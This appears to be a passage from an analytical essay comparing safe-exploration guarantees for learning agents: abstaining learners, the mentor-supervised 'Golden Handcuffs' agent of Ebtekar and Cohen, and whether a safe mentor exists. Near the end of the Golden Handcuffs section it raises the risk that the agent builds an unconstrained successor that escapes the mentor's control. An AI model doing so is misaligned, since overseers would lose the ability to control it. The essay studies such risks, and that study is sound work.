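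Being careful doesn't help if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose every input is at distance T. The policy might earn 1 everywhere, or it might lose about LT at that distance. Acting once to find out risks a loss of order T, and never acting may forgo a reward of 1 in every round, so no learner can guarantee sublinear regret.

The algorithm acts only within a distance of ln T from the origin and abstains everywhere else. It divides this region into small cubes and acts in each cube until the results show that acting there loses on average. With T = 1,000,000 rounds and L = 1, the region extends about 14 from the origin, so acting once in it has an expected loss of at most about 14.

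The regret has two parts. One comes from testing the cubes and is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The other is T times the probability that an input lies outside the trusted region, where the learner may forgo rewards. If the probability that an input's distance exceeds r is 1/r, then over a million rounds about 7 per cent of the inputs lie outside, and the learner may forgo a total reward of about 72,000.

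For a million rounds in one dimension, the first part of the bound is about 10,000 without logarithms. A factor of (ln T)² raises it to about 1.9 million. A learner that always abstains has a regret of at most one million, so the bound gives a worse guarantee than always abstaining unless its hidden constant is well below 1.

This is also a weaker kind of guarantee than the one with a mentor, because the learner discovers bad cubes by acting in them and so limits the size of its mistakes but doesn't avoid them. Liaw and Plaut point out that any particular loss stops counting as irreparable in their model once T is large enough. This may suit a trading system with a large reserve of money, but not a surgical robot, since later successful operations don't undo a death.

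### An agent with too much to lose

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a Bayesian agent whose model of the world extends Solomonoff's mixture from predictors to environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a reward of −L possible, where L is large. After a long run of high rewards, the agent believes that a new plan can improve its situation only slightly and might lead to −L.

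A mentor takes over whenever the best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. If L is 999,999, a 2-in-a-million chance of receiving −L forever is enough for the mentor to take over. The mentor also takes control at random times so that the agent can learn by watching the mentor.

The safety theorem concerns events that a short program can recognise. For any such event, the mixture contains worlds that match everything the agent has seen but give −L forever once the event happens. The agent can't get evidence against these worlds until the event occurs. The same fact caused trouble in Yudkowsky's example, but Ebtekar and Cohen use it to make the agent cautious. If a program of k bits can recognise the event, the agent gives these worlds a combined probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ, up to a constant factor. If L is larger than a constant times 2ᵏ, the agent will not cause the event by its own choice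 until a mentor has caused it.

For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be at least about 10³⁰, even if the constant is 1. The number of rounds in which the agent calls on the mentor because expected value is low is also bounded, but the bound grows in proportion to L. With a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to planning about 100 rounds ahead, the bound exceeds 10³² rounds. At this level of safety, the theorem doesn't show that the agent would act on its own within a realistic time.

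The random handovers become rarer, but slowly. With the same discount factor, a handover around the millionth round lasts about 230 rounds and the next one begins about 100 rounds after it ends, so the mentor is still in control about 70 per cent of the time.

Ebtekar and Cohen say the agent's regret against its best mentor is of order T^(2/3), apart from small factors. Their theorem bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls at that order, which guarantees only that the ordinary sum is at most of order T^(5/6). Each shortfall compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent already in a trap would have no shortfall. Protection against traps therefore has to come from the safety theorem.

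No computer can run the agent exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that it avoids harmless new events along with dangerous ones, so it can't achieve anything that requires an unprecedented step its mentors would never take. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop even after taking over the original agent.

### Is there a safe mentor?

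Each of these guarantees relies on something that is safe before learning starts. In the table, n is the number of dimensions, and the rates omit logarithms.

| Approach | What must already be safe | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Search with an oracle | At least one policy | No catastrophe, if the search is complete and the oracle is right |
| Paid checks | One action, and the checks themselves | Regret and checks of order T^(5/6) |
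| Asking a mentor | The mentor's policy | Added chance of catastrophe of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) |
| Asking in a world with traps | The mentor's policy | Policy regret of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Abstaining | Doing nothing | Regret of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus rewards forgone on distant inputs |
| Golden Handcuffs | Every mentor | The agent is never the first to cause an event with a short description |

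The guarantee means little unless the mentor is extremely safe. If the mentor's risk is one in a million per round, the mentor has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million rounds, and a learner with a regret of 0.01 may have a 36 per cent chance. If the risk is one in 100,000, the mentor's chance falls to about 1 in 22,000, so any learner, however reckless, has almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better not to build the application.

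The mentor must also have time to answer. At one minute per question, 100,000 questions take about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. That may be practical for a surgical system that operates for decades. In ten dimensions, the 720,000 questions would take about six years of full-time work, and each separately trained system would need its own answers. The theorems also assume that the learner can wait for the reply, which is impossible when a car is about to crash. Christiano's model avoids this problem by using the oracle only before the episode starts.

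The mentor must also know what to do in exactly the cases that are new to the learner, which is a harder requirement to meet. A supervising doctor has often seen cases that the learner hasn't. But a new disease is new to both, and the model still assumes that the mentor's answer is safe. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the related problem that a mentor who takes over inherits the situation that earlier actions have created. For example, a driver who gets the wheel two seconds before a collision may have no safe action left.

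These requirements are harder to meet when the learner is more capable than any human. Ebtekar and Cohen allow trusted AI systems as mentors, and suggest formally verifying that more powerful ones are safe. But designers who could verify that a mentor was both safe and capable enough to supervise the system would already have solved much of the problem they needed the mentor to solve.
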